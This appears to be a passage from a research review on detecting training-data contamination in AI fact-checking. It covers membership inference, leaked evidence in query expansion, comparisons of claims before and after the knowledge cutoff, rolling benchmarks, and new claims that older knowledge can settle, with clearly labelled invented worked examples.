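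The exact matches are more convincing, at least for long and peculiar options. But the test is hard to apply to fact-checks, which have no wrong options to hide. Hiding an unusual word in the claim would reveal whether the model had seen the claim. (Lu and Setiawan replace names with placeholders for a different purpose, to see whether the verdict changes.) Hiding the ruling would just make it a closed-book test again.

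### Likelihood tests

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method uses the probabilities the model gives to the tokens x₁, …, xₙ of the text. Their average surprise, called the loss, is

loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Training lowers a model's loss on the training texts, so a low loss on a text is a sign that the model has seen it. More elaborate methods correct for some texts being easy to predict even if the model has never seen them. All these methods need token probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal in full.

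Researchers score these methods by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data barely beat guessing in most settings. They give two reasons. Developers train on enormous collections and go through them only a few times, so a single text has little effect on the model. Texts outside the collection also often repeat material inside it, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

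*CheckMIABench* (2026) took a snapshot of each model partway through training and compared documents the model had already seen with documents it would see later. Both groups were random samples of the same collection, so methods could not tell them apart by date or topic. No method had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any of the models, which had between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on newer and larger models and found a best AUC of 0.68.

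Methods that use more compute can do better. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that LiRA, which compares the model with reference models that the tester trains, easily beats guessing on pretrained language models. But training the reference models takes a lot of compute, and the tester needs data similar to the developer's training data.

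Fact-checks are also hard to test because the obvious examples of unseen text are articles published after the knowledge cutoff. These mention new people and events, so they differ from older articles in more than whether the model was trained on them. Shi and colleagues found that none of the methods that work without labelled examples was reliable under such mismatches, which changed AUCs by as much as 0.42. A method may therefore appear to detect training data when it only separates old news from new. If an old fact-check was not in the training data, such a method would presumably still classify it as though it were.

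Another problem is that a model can learn PolitiFact's ruling from near-copies of PolitiFact's page, so checking whether the page itself was in the training data does not fully settle whether the ruling was. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it. Near-copies cause the same problem for counterfactual memorization.

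### The french fries claim with a comparison group

Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2024, and a researcher wants to know whether the model remembers PolitiFact's July 2024 ruling on the fries. Given only the claim, the model answers "False", but that may be a guess. To interpret the answer, the researcher needs to know how often the model is right about similar claims whose rulings were not in its training data.

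The researcher therefore takes 200 PolitiFact claims from before the cutoff, including the one about the fries, and 200 from after it, with a similar mix of speakers, topics and labels. The researcher needs to screen the newer claims because an old hoax may return after the cutoff. The claim about the fries would have been a bad comparison claim for GPT-4o because of Full Fact's earlier article. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) also found newly published claims that a model can settle with older facts.

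The researcher then sets three tasks, without search. The results here are invented.

| Task | Older claims | Newer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the second half of the claim word for word | 8% | 1% |
| Name an outside source that PolitiFact's article cites | 25% | 10% |
| Give PolitiFact's exact label, out of six | 45% | 30% |

If the model completes the post about the fries word for word, the post was very probably in its training data, because the model hardly ever does this with claims that can't have been there. A word-for-word completion doesn't show whether the ruling was in the training data too.

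In the second task, the model has to name a source that the article used. For the claim about the fries, a good answer would be the magazine that tracks large landowners. Such an answer suggests that the article was in the training data but doesn't prove it, because the model may know the magazine from other reports about Gates's farmland, and because it names a correct source for 10% of the newer claims by guessing. Asking for the article's publication month would be unfair, because a model will rarely name a month after its own cutoff and so would score close to zero on the newer claims even if it were good at guessing months.

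The third task measures whether the model can reproduce rulings. Assume that it either remembers a ruling or answers as well as it does on the newer claims, and let m be the share of older rulings it remembers. Then

0.45 = m + (1 − m) × 0.30,

which gives m ≈ 0.21. Memory would account for 0.21 of the 0.45, a little under half of the correct labels on older claims. For the fries the share would be lower still, because the model can guess "False" more successfully than rarer labels. With 200 claims in each group, the gap of 15 points also has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

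Even a clear gap would not measure memory of rulings alone. The training data contains news about the older events as well as the fact-checks, so the 15 points include verdicts the model worked out from facts it recalled. The comparison group shows how much guessing contributes on average, but not how the model reached a particular verdict.

### Evidence that models write from memory

Yoon and colleagues used a different method to look for leaked knowledge in three fact-checking datasets. They studied query expansion, a search technique in which a language model writes a passage about a claim and a search engine then uses that passage to look for real evidence. The technique's inventors call these passages hypothetical documents, on the assumption that they need not be accurate to help the search. Yoon and colleagues suspected that the models were often reproducing evidence from their training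 data.

Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1, wrote passages for 6,666 claims from FEVER, 3,563 from AVeriTeC and 693 from SciFact, a dataset of claims that annotators checked against scientific abstracts. For AVeriTeC, one of the prompts asked for a fact-checking article. The researchers used the passages to search for documents in two ways. Query2doc adds the passage to five copies of the claim and runs a keyword search. HyDE turns the passage and the claim into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looks for documents with vectors close to the average of the two.

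They then compared each passage with the dataset's gold evidence, which annotators had recorded for the claim. After removing sentences that merely repeated the claim, they asked GPT-4o-mini whether any piece of gold evidence entailed any sentence in the passage, meaning that the sentence must be true if the evidence is. They counted the claim as matched if at least one sentence was entailed.

The share of matched claims ranged from 27.6%, for Gemini 1.5 Flash on SciFact, to 83.5%, for GPT-4o-mini on FEVER. On AVeriTeC, the only one of the three built from published fact-checks, the share was between 37.4% and 68.0%. The automatic check seems reasonably sound, because two of the researchers read 1,000 passages for AVeriTeC claims and got similar figures. They found all or part of the gold evidence in 50.8% of the passages written by one model and 59.6% of those written by another.

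Expansion helped on average with all three datasets, but the matched claims did much better than the others. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini with Query2doc. For FEVER and SciFact, it shows the percentage of gold evidence in the top five search results. For AVeriTeC, it shows the macro-F1 of the final verdicts, multiplied by 100.

| | No expansion, all claims | Expansion, all claims | Expansion, matched | Expansion, unmatched |
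|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 31.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| SciFact | 51.2 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 45.9 |
| AVeriTeC | 32.0 | 32.6 | 38.3 | 27.6 |

With expansion, unmatched claims scored below the average for all claims without expansion. The other models mostly showed the same pattern, but with HyDE and Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, even unmatched FEVER claims scored above the average without expansion. Yoon and colleagues conclude that expansion helped consistently only when the model had written something the evidence supports, and that leaked knowledge may therefore have inflated the technique's reported benefits.

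Matched claims may simply be easier, which would explain part of this. They may, for instance, concern famous people about whom both the model and Wikipedia contain plenty of information. Search might then do better on them with or without a passage. Ruling this out would require the scores without expansion for matched and unmatched claims separately, but the paper gives them only for all claims together.

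On FEVER, for example, about 76% of the claims were matched. Suppose that, without expansion, the search had found 36.1% of the evidence for matched claims and 15% for unmatched ones. The overall average would be 31%, as reported. Expansion would then have raised these shares to 40.5% and 23.8%, helping the unmatched claims more. The two starting values are made up, but they are consistent with the published table. The researchers could settle the question by splitting their existing results without expansion into matched and unmatched claims.

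This objection does not affect the match rates, but they are evidence that a model knows about a claim's subject, which it need not have learned from a leaked ruling. A vague sentence can count as a match. For example, gold evidence that Bill Gates owns a farm in Washington state that supplies McDonald's entails the sentence "Bill Gates owns farmland", which a model could have learned almost anywhere. In one of the paper's examples, a passage about the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg contains the recorded evidence but also mentions her lung cancer, which is not in that evidence, so the model was evidently drawing on wider knowledge of her life and not just repeating the dataset.

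Yoon and colleagues show that models can often supply part of the evidence before any search takes place. A system that appears to find evidence and then weigh it may therefore have started with the answer. The researchers do not claim a causal link between particular training data and the passages.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

All of these methods can miss a ruling that the model has learned, most obviously when the ruling was paraphrased in the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found reworded duplicates of test items throughout the training data of OLMo 3, although its developers had worked hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on such duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning test, by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a comparison test did not change.

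Searching by meaning instead of exact wording would find more matches, but it is risky with fact-checks. The false Facebook post and the milder meme that Snopes called factual mean nearly the same thing, so a search tool could easily treat them as duplicates. A tester would then mistake the ruling on one for evidence that the model had seen the opposite ruling on the other.

A text search can also miss rulings that appear in translation. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites research in which reworded or translated test items got past standard filters, and a model with 13 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on tests it had in effect already seen. Fact-checks are especially exposed to this problem because the same hoaxes spread between countries and organisations debunk them in dozens of languages. Searching the training data for PolitiFact's English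 text would find none of those translated or foreign-language articles.

A model can also learn a ruling from another model. Developers often train new models on text written by older ones, which is called distillation. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, warn that test material can leak this way, or through datasets that borrow from the original, even when its owners restrict access. Suppose an older model has learned from PolitiFact that the claim about the fries is false and repeats this in a made-up conversation. A newer model trained on that conversation can learn the ruling without training on any fact-checks, and a search of its training data for PolitiFact's name or wording would find nothing.

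If a commercial model's training data is closed, outsiders can search Common Crawl instead, but the developer may have filtered out pages found in Common Crawl or bought news archives that it doesn't include. The other methods test the model's behaviour, for example by asking it to complete a fact-check article. A model that fails this test may still have memorised the ruling.

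## Comparing claims from before and after the knowledge cutoff

A model cannot have memorized a ruling published after its training data ended. If memory accounts for much of a model's score on old fact-checks, its accuracy should fall on claims made after the knowledge cutoff. Testing this requires only a date for each claim, not access to the training data, and researchers have run this test in at least seven studies. Some found a steep fall in accuracy, some no change, and some a rise.

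Any such change can have two causes. Suppose a model remembers a share m of the older rulings and gets a share g of the other claims right, by guessing or from related facts. Then

accuracy before − accuracy after = m × (1 − g for older claims) + (g for older claims − g for newer claims).

The term containing m is the contribution of memory. The rest depends on whether the newer claims are harder or easier for a model that remembers no rulings. If m is 0.30 and g is 0.60 for the older claims, the model gets 72% of them right. If the newer claims are easier, with g at 0.72, it also gets 72% of those right, so the comparison shows no difference even though the model remembers 30% of the older rulings.

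The tester also has to know when the training data ends, and the model has to be as likely to answer questions about new claims as about old ones, but the tester can't safely assume either condition holds.

### Where the training data ends

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) states that the "vast majority" of GPT-4's pretraining data ends in September 2021. A footnote adds that training also included a small amount of more recent data.

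In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured models' knowledge cutoffs by testing them on news events. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025 and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as when the actor Adan Canto died. The same language model then scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2, and a statistical algorithm looked for dates at which the average score changed abruptly. It could find several such dates for one model.

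| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Measured changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
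| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. A claim from 2024 is therefore neither clearly before nor clearly after its cutoff. A tester who trusted GPT-OSS-120B's declared cutoff would count claims from early 2024 as old, although the model has little knowledge of that period. This would make the groups before and after the cutoff more alike and hide part of any drop in performance between them.

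Pęzik and colleagues suggest that several changes within one model may correspond to separate stages of training. That explanation is doubtful for February 2023, because at least eleven models from nine developers have a change dated 19 or 26 February, and it would be odd for so many companies to end a training stage at almost the same time. The developers may all have used a source that contains less material after that point. Or the questions about later events may be harder, in which case the method detected a change in difficulty, not a cutoff.

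Refusals also complicate the comparison, because developers can train a model to decline questions about anything after its stated cutoff, even if its training data covers some later events. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions about events after December 2024, while GPT-OSS-120B refused only 32% of questions about events after its own measured cutoff and mostly gave wrong answers instead.

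### The event, the claim and the ruling

Even with an exact cutoff, the tester has to choose whether to compare it with the date of the claim or the date of the fact-check. Someone posted the claim about the french fries on 8 July 2024, and PolitiFact ruled on it on 11 July. If a model's training data ended on 9 July, the claim would count as pre-cutoff by the date it was posted, although the model could not have learned PolitiFact's ruling. A three-day gap hardly matters in a study that covers years, but fact-checkers sometimes rule on a claim long after someone made it.

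The opposite mismatch is more common. Saju and colleagues warn that a claim made after the cutoff may concern an event from before it, and a model can still answer many such claims from memory. Older rulings on the same hoax, such as Full Fact's September 2023 article on the fries, cause a similar problem.

The relevant date is when any organisation first ruled on the claim if the concern is memorized verdicts, and when the event happened if it is knowledge of the event. Quelle and Bovet used the date of the claim instead, as did Saju and colleagues. That date is the easiest to get because fact-checkers usually record it.

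### Opposite results for the same models

*Global-Liar* (2024) reports that several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all with a cutoff of September 2021, were clearly less accurate on statements made after the cutoff. In a statistical model of whether an answer was correct, the coefficient for these statements was about −0.69, which means the odds of a correct answer were about half as high as for older statements (e^−0.69 ≈ 0.5). A language model that got 80% of older statements right (odds of 4 to 1) would get about 67% of newer ones right (2 to 1).

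The June version of GPT-4 had the largest fall and did worse on the newer statements than most of the earlier versions. All of these versions had the same official cutoff, so something else must explain the difference, such as changes in how readily the model gives a definite answer.

Quelle and Bovet also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but found no sudden fall in accuracy after September 2021 on their PolitiFact claims. Accuracy without search rose over the years. They suggest that OpenAI's later training on human feedback added knowledge of recent events. This is possible. The second change measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo, in April 2022, is consistent with it, although that change was measured on a later version of the model.

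Their test was also not very sensitive. The claims ran from 2007 to 2022, and only about the last 15 months came after the cutoff. If the 3,000 claims were spread evenly over time, fewer than 250 came from those months. The main curve in their plot is a one-year rolling average, which would make an abrupt fall look gradual.

Results for GPT-4o conflict even more sharply. In *RealFactBench*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025, using the same split for all seven models. Saju and colleagues instead split their 61,514 multilingual claims at each model's own cutoff.

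| Study and model | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Macro-F1 | 70.07 | 48.74 |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Macro-F1 | 72.91 | 64.36 |
| Saju and colleagues, GPT-4o | Accuracy | 72.57 | 80.45 |
| Saju and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Accuracy | 66.05 | 79.75 |
| Saju and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 63.33 | 68.55 |

All seven models in RealFactBench did worse on claims from 2025 than on earlier ones. The correlation between GPT-4o's verdicts and the correct labels fell from 0.405 to −0.022, which is no better than guessing.

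Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, found both trends. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and other models, without search, on 9,244 PolitiFact claims and 3,212 Snopes claims from 2015 to 2024. On Snopes, GPT-4o was nearly perfect on old claims but did worse on claims from near and after its cutoff. On PolitiFact, the models did steadily better on newer claims, including those from 2024, after their cutoffs. Since the models were the same and the years nearly the same, the difference must lie in the claims.

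### What else changes with the date

The easiest confound to demonstrate is a change in the proportion of true and false claims. Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, tested four open models on 25 true and 25 false claims from each year from 2013 to 2023. For 2024 they used 470 false claims and only 30 true ones, because they could find no more true claims. They moved one model's results to an appendix because so many of its responses were faulty. For the other three, the F1 score for true claims was much lower in 2024 than before, while the score for false claims was higher.

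The change in labels alone could produce what looks like a loss of knowledge about only true claims. For example, a hypothetical model might recognise 60% of true claims and 80% of false ones, whatever their date.

| | 2013–2023 (275 true, 275 false) | 2024 (30 true, 470 false) |
|---|---|---|
| True claims it gets right | 165 | 18 |
| False claims it calls true | 55 | 94 |
| F1, "true" | 0.67 | 0.25 |
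| F1, "false" | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The model is exactly as good on claims from 2024 as on earlier ones, but its F1 for "true" falls sharply because the false claims it wrongly accepts now outnumber the few true claims it recognises. Fontana and colleagues mention the composition of the data as one possible explanation for their result. Recall for each label would have been a better measure, since it does not depend on how many claims carry the other label.

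A change in the mix of labels may also have raised the later scores in the study by Quelle and Bovet. Their sample was balanced over the whole period, but not necessarily within each year. With the six labels merged into two, GPT-3.5 without search correctly classified about 84% of the claims on the false side and about 43% of the others. If the share of claims on the false side rose from half to three quarters, its accuracy would rise from about 64% to 74% without any change in the model.

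Chen and colleagues, however, balanced true and false claims, and PolitiFact claims still got easier over time. To find out why, they trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model with far less world knowledge, to label the claims. It also did better on claims from recent years. Neither removing the speaker and date nor rewording the claims changed the trend. GPT-4o's ratings of true claims stayed about the same over time, while its ratings of false claims moved towards "implausible".

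Chen and colleagues read some of the false claims and found that the older ones often exaggerated something real, so a checker would have to consult public records. More of the recent ones were sensational and had little factual basis. Chen and colleagues conclude that recognising patterns and using common sense is now often enough to judge claims on PolitiFact. Their reading is informal evidence, but the result with RoBERTa supports it, since that model could hardly have known about the events.

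The topics and sources of claims also change over time. In the data of Saju and colleagues, claims up to 2020 come mostly from X-Fact and later ones from the public ClaimReview feed, so comparing GPT-3.5's accuracy on claims from before and after its September 2021 cutoff largely means comparing two collections. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 37.1% of claims about the economy and the environment but 21.9% of those about health. If the pandemic raised the share of health claims in later years, that alone could raise accuracy.

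A model that refuses more often on claims from after its cutoff can appear worse or better, depending on how researchers count refusals. Suppose it answers 100 old claims and gets 70 right, then answers only the 50 easiest of 100 new claims and gets 42 right. Its accuracy on the claims it answered rises from 70% to 84%, although it gets 28 fewer claims right. GPT-4o's accuracy in the study by Saju and colleagues evidently covers only the claims it answered, so some of its apparent improvement could come from refusing harder claims.

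In RealFactBench, GPT-4o labelled 7.5% of claims from before 2024 "Unknown", compared with 29% of claims from 2025. If these answers count as errors, they explain part of the fall in its score. They cannot explain every model's fall, because Moonshot-V1, a Chinese model, scored 17 points lower on the newer claims while its share of "Unknown" answers rose by less than seven points. The older group probably also has more general-knowledge claims, which come from earlier datasets and make up 23% of the whole set. All the models rarely labelled these claims "Unknown".

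### Live news with errors added

Chen and colleagues built a test from news that the models could not have seen, because new PolitiFact claims seemed too easy. They collected 431 NBC News stories from the first two weeks of March 2024 and had GPT-4o rewrite each one with "some believable factual errors". The false version differs from the true one in a few details but not in general style, so a model cannot reject it merely for sounding like a hoax.

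In each of several rounds of rewriting, GPT-4o produced eight versions of a story, and a filter removed those that did not contradict the original or that changed too much of it. A detector, also GPT-4o, rated how plausible the remaining versions were. The most plausible one went into the next round with the detector's explanation of what had seemed wrong with it, so that GPT-4o could hide the error better.

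One story concerned Iran's parliamentary election, the first since the mass protests of 2022 over the compulsory hijab. An early version moved the election to Saudi Arabia, and the detector flagged this because Saudi Arabia does not elect a parliament. By the fifth round, the story had moved the election back to Iran but attributed the protests to a building collapse in Abadan, and the detector's rating had risen from about 2 out of 10 to about 9.

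After removing rewrites that contained no real error, the researchers had 402 true and 402 false stories. The table shows GPT-4o's AUC, as a percentage, for ranking true stories above false ones, so guessing scores 50.

| Evidence available to GPT-4o | First version | Last version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 48.8 | 9.7 |
| Collection of March 2024 news | 82.4 | 64.9 | 17.5 |
| Google results | 93.1 | 86.1 | 7.0 |

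The 17.5-point fall measures how much the repeated rewriting misled the detector, not the difference between claims from before and after a cutoff. It is largest for the detector whose explanations guided the rewriting. The row without evidence is more relevant to memory. In that row, GPT-4o was already close to guessing on the first version, so its good scores on recent PolitiFact claims do not mean it can judge new events in general.

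The stories can be checked. The researchers tested themselves on 100 examples from the last round, with the labels hidden and Google available, and got 99% right. But a language model wrote all the false stories by changing a detail in an accurate article, and people who spread rumours don't usually work that way. So scores on this test may be a poor guide to how a model would do on the claims that fact-checkers receive.

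### Two models with different cutoffs

A tester can avoid much of the problem of claims changing over time by comparing two models on the same claims. In a hypothetical test, an older model's training data ends in mid-2022 and a newer model's in mid-2024. The tester gives both models 500 fact-checked claims from each of 2021, 2023 and 2025, without search. The 2021 rulings could be in both models' training data, the 2023 rulings only in the newer model's, and the 2025 rulings in neither.

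| | Claims from 2021 | Claims from 2023 | Claims from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| Newer model | 76% | 88% | 78% |
| Gap | 6 points | 16 points | 6 points |

The newer model improved by 12 points between 2021 and 2023, although it could have learned the rulings from both years, so the 2023 claims were evidently easier. The older model should have gained about 12 points as well, but it gained only two. The 10-point difference estimates how much the newer model benefited from having the rulings and news of 2023 in its training data. Researchers who tested only the older model would have found no fall in its score after its cutoff, and might have concluded that memory didn't matter.

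Comparing the gaps between the two models gives the same figure. The newer model leads by 16 points on claims from 2023, but it also leads by six points on claims that both models could have seen. Subtracting this general advantage leaves 10 points. Differences in difficulty, topics and labels cancel out because both models answer the same claims.

This works only if easier claims help both models equally. A stronger model might benefit more from them, or less if it is already close to 100%. The claims from 2025 provide a check. Neither model can have seen those rulings, so the gap should return to about six points, as it does here. Even with 500 claims a year, the estimate of 10 points has a margin of error of about seven points, or somewhat less if the models tend to get the same claims wrong.

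Two successive models of similar size from one developer would make the best pair, since they are likely to refuse for similar reasons. A control model trained only on text written before the claims could also replace the older model. With either design, researchers can't tell whether a model is remembering a ruling or news about the same event.

### Benchmarks that keep adding claims

A regularly updated benchmark gives testers claims from after the latest knowledge cutoffs. *VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) collects fact-checks through ClaimReview and adds 1,000 claims every quarter. By the first quarter of 2026 it had 25,000 claims, many with images or videos, in 54 languages from 104 fact-checking organisations.

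Half of each quarter's claims are true, which removes the problem of a changing mix of true and false claims. Fact-checkers confirm few claims, so the researchers had to create most of the true ones by having language models correct false claims using the fact-checking article. The post about the french fries might become "Some of the potatoes in McDonald's french fries come from farmland owned by Bill Gates". A model that vaguely remembers a debunking of that story would wrongly judge the corrected claim false.

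Each claim has a score from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (acceptable as it stands), and the model answers on the same scale. The benchmark measures the average squared error. A confident answer in the wrong direction has a squared error of up to 4, and always answering 0, for "not enough information", gives an average of about 1.

Without search, every model tested had a higher error on claims from after its knowledge cutoff than on earlier ones. The average error rose from about 0.6 to more than 0.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from around 0.3 to more than 0.7. Videos, which are harder to check, became more common over the years, but the error also rose on text-only claims.

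This is better evidence for an effect of the cutoff than the earlier studies provide, because the labels are balanced and the models have different cutoffs. It is still not conclusive. Error would also be higher after every cutoff if claims had steadily become harder, and the quarterly comparison uses only 100 claims per quarter. Comparing two models' error on claims from the months between their cutoffs would be more informative than comparing each model's average error before and after its own cutoff.

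On the claims from early 2026, which came after all the models' cutoffs, Gemini 3.1 Pro without search had an error of 1.21 on true claims and only 0.05 on false ones. It evidently leaned towards "false" when it lacked information about a claim. Search cut the overall error of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, from 0.45 to 0.18.

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) start from news events instead of fact-checks, and plan to add new events every month. For November 2025, they took 737 events from Google News, had a language model write 4,392 claims about them, and had people check the claims. Since no fact-checking organisation has ruled on these claims, a model cannot remember a ruling, though it can learn about the events once its training data includes them.

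Xu and colleagues provide the evidence available three days before the event, on the day of the headline and three days later. In one version of the task, the correct label depends on whether that evidence is enough to judge the claim. The label is "ambiguous" for 3,698 of the claims three days before the event, but for only 1,489 three days after it. A model trained on text that reports the outcome may therefore get the early version wrong by giving a definite verdict. The researchers also replace names with invented ones and count how many verdicts change, to test whether the model relies on memorized information about particular people.

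Both benchmarks lose value as newer models come out. GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff, at the end of August 2025, falls after 22 of the 25 quarters in VERITAS, and Rothermel and colleagues consider only the newest quarter generally suitable for testing. They have promised updates until the end of 2028, but the updates depend on fact-checkers continuing to publish rulings in the ClaimReview format.

A model's score applies only to the month or quarter of claims it was tested on, because the next set may be harder or easier. To compare a new model with an old one, a tester has to run both on the newest claims, which is possible only while the developer still offers the old model. Claims too old for this test can still serve as the "before" group, as long as the tester knows which models could have seen them in training.

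## New claims that old knowledge can settle

In December 2025, fact-checkers looked into a claim that a town in England had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The claim was accurate, but the event was three years old: Scarborough had called off its display in December 2022 to protect a visiting Arctic walrus, and the BBC had reported it. If a model's training data ends in early 2025, the data may well include reports of the cancellation, even though it cannot include the later fact-check.

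This is a problem for benchmarks that rely on new claims to keep memory out of the score. Rothermel and colleagues interpret the rise in error after the cutoff as strong evidence that models partly store older claims and their verdicts. Even if they are right, a new claim may not be new to the model. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* tries to measure how often old knowledge is enough to settle a new claim. It counts a claim as contaminated for a model if the model already knows enough to supply the evidence that human fact-checkers used. This broad definition includes cases where the model recalls facts but has never seen a ruling, and recalling facts counts as cheating only for some purposes.

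### Writing the fact-check from memory

The researchers collected 901 English-language claims from the last quarter of 2025. For comparison, they took 491 claims from AVeriTeC, the newest of which dates from October 2020. They tested six models. The knowledge cutoff is October 2023 for GPT-4o mini, January 2025 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. It is unknown for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-122B.

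Each model received a claim and wrote a fact-checking article about it from memory. GPT-4o mini then extracted the statements of evidence from this article and from the real one, leaving out sentences that only restated the claim. Software paired the two sets of statements and computed

s = (1/n) × max Σ f(mᵢ, rⱼ),

where r₁, …, rₙ are the items from the real article, the mᵢ are the model's items, and f is the similarity of two items. Each item can belong to only one pair, and "max" means that the software chooses the pairing with the highest total. The formula comes from Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVERITEC*, who introduced it to score evidence that systems find on the web.

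Suppose the real article about the french fries yields three items and a model's article yields two, with these invented similarities:

| Model's item | Real: a farm owned by Gates supplies McDonald's | Real: two other growers supply it too | Real: McDonald's UK has at least 110 British suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's buys from many growers, one of them on Gates's land | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
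| Gates owns farmland in Washington state | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Pairing "many growers" with the two other growers and the farmland with Gates's farm gives 0.75 + 0.70 = 1.45. This is a higher total than using the best single match, 0.80, which leaves at most 0.35 for the sentence about farmland and so totals at most 1.15. The British suppliers have no match and add nothing. The score is 1.45 / 3 ≈ 0.48.

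The researchers measured similarity in three ways. METEOR compares the words of two texts, and they kept the threshold of 0.25 that Schlichtkrull and colleagues had recommended for it. The other two measures compare meaning, each using an embedding model, one from Google and one from Alibaba, to turn each item into a vector. For these measures, f is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

The researchers set the semantic threshold using 180 of the new claims, which two annotators with expertise in journalism or fact-checking had judged. A threshold of about 0.6 agreed best with the annotators' labels, matching 75.6% of them with Google's model and 82.2% with Alibaba's. Agreement would probably be a little lower on other claims, because the researchers chose the threshold to fit these 180. The invented score of 0.48 would fall below the threshold.

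### Between a sixth and a third of the claims

The new claims had lower average scores than the AVeriTeC claims for every model, by 3 to 5 points out of 100 with METEOR and 6 to 11 with the semantic measures. Still, between 17.09% (GPT-5.2) and 29.30% (Qwen3.5) of the new claims passed all three thresholds. The researchers note that Qwen3.5's training data may extend into the last quarter of 2025, so some of the claims that passed may predate its cutoff. Among the four models with known cutoffs, the highest share was 22.97%.

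The paper gives four examples of claims that passed every threshold for all six models. One is the claim about the walrus. Another says that in 1986 Ronald Reagan signed the Emergency Medical Treatment and Active Labor Act (EMTALA), which required emergency rooms to treat anyone regardless of immigration status. Both claims are about past events, and nothing that happened in 2025 could change whether those events took place.

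A model's old knowledge may not settle the claim that British residents over 60 can get a free lifetime exemption from the television licence. Since 2020 the BBC has paid for the licences of people over 75 who receive a certain benefit. A model may know this rule, but the rule settles the claim only if the government has not changed it since the model's cutoff.

The remaining example is the claim that Barron Trump announced a run for the Senate in 2028. The researchers present it as a new claim that a model can refute by combining two old facts, that he was born in March 2006 and that the Constitution requires senators to be at least 30. These facts make the announcement unlikely but don't rule it out, because someone who is too young to serve can still announce a run.

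In *Barron Trump Did NOT Announce 2028 Senate Run*, written for Lead Stories, Schenk (2025) therefore went beyond calculating Barron Trump's age and searched X for the hashtag that had supposedly gone viral. He found four posts since Trump's nineteenth birthday, none of which mentioned the Senate. A Google News search turned up no report of the speech. The results of those searches could not have been in the training data of any model with a cutoff before November 2025. Without them, a model can give the right verdict from memory but cannot supply the most direct evidence on whether Trump announced a run.

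### What a high score means

GPT-4o mini's results are a reason to doubt that the flags measure knowledge alone. GPT-4o mini is much smaller than GPT-5.2 and its training data ends almost two years earlier, yet 23% of the new claims passed all three thresholds for GPT-4o mini and only 17% for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o mini is unlikely to know more about late 2025. It is more likely that the two models write different kinds of articles.

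One difference could be length. A model can raise its score by writing more, because an extra item can raise the total but never lower it. The researchers say that dividing by the number of real items prevents this, but it does so only partly. In the french fries example, suppose the model adds that McDonald's publishes information about its suppliers, and this has a similarity of 0.50 to the item about British suppliers. The score rises to 1.95 / 3 = 0.65, enough to pass the semantic threshold, although the new sentence doesn't identify the suppliers.

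*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) reports a similar effect in a competition that used the same formula. Adding two copies of each question to a simple system's output raised its evidence score by two points. The organisers also had people rate 278 sets of retrieved evidence. The METEOR score had a correlation of only 0.005 with people's ratings of how much of the reference evidence a system had found. One set scored high because its wording was similar to the reference, even though its numbers contradicted it.

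METEOR can also miss real matches. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues had two sets of annotators collect evidence for the same 100 claims, the average METEOR score between the two sets of evidence was only 0.22, below the threshold of 0.25. *Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) gives the example of a claim about drinking in South Africa. One annotator might record the country's rank in Africa and another the litres each person drinks, and both could be valid steps towards a verdict. The paper's scorer, which uses language models, had a correlation of about 0.3 with the same human ratings of coverage, which is better than METEOR's but still modest.

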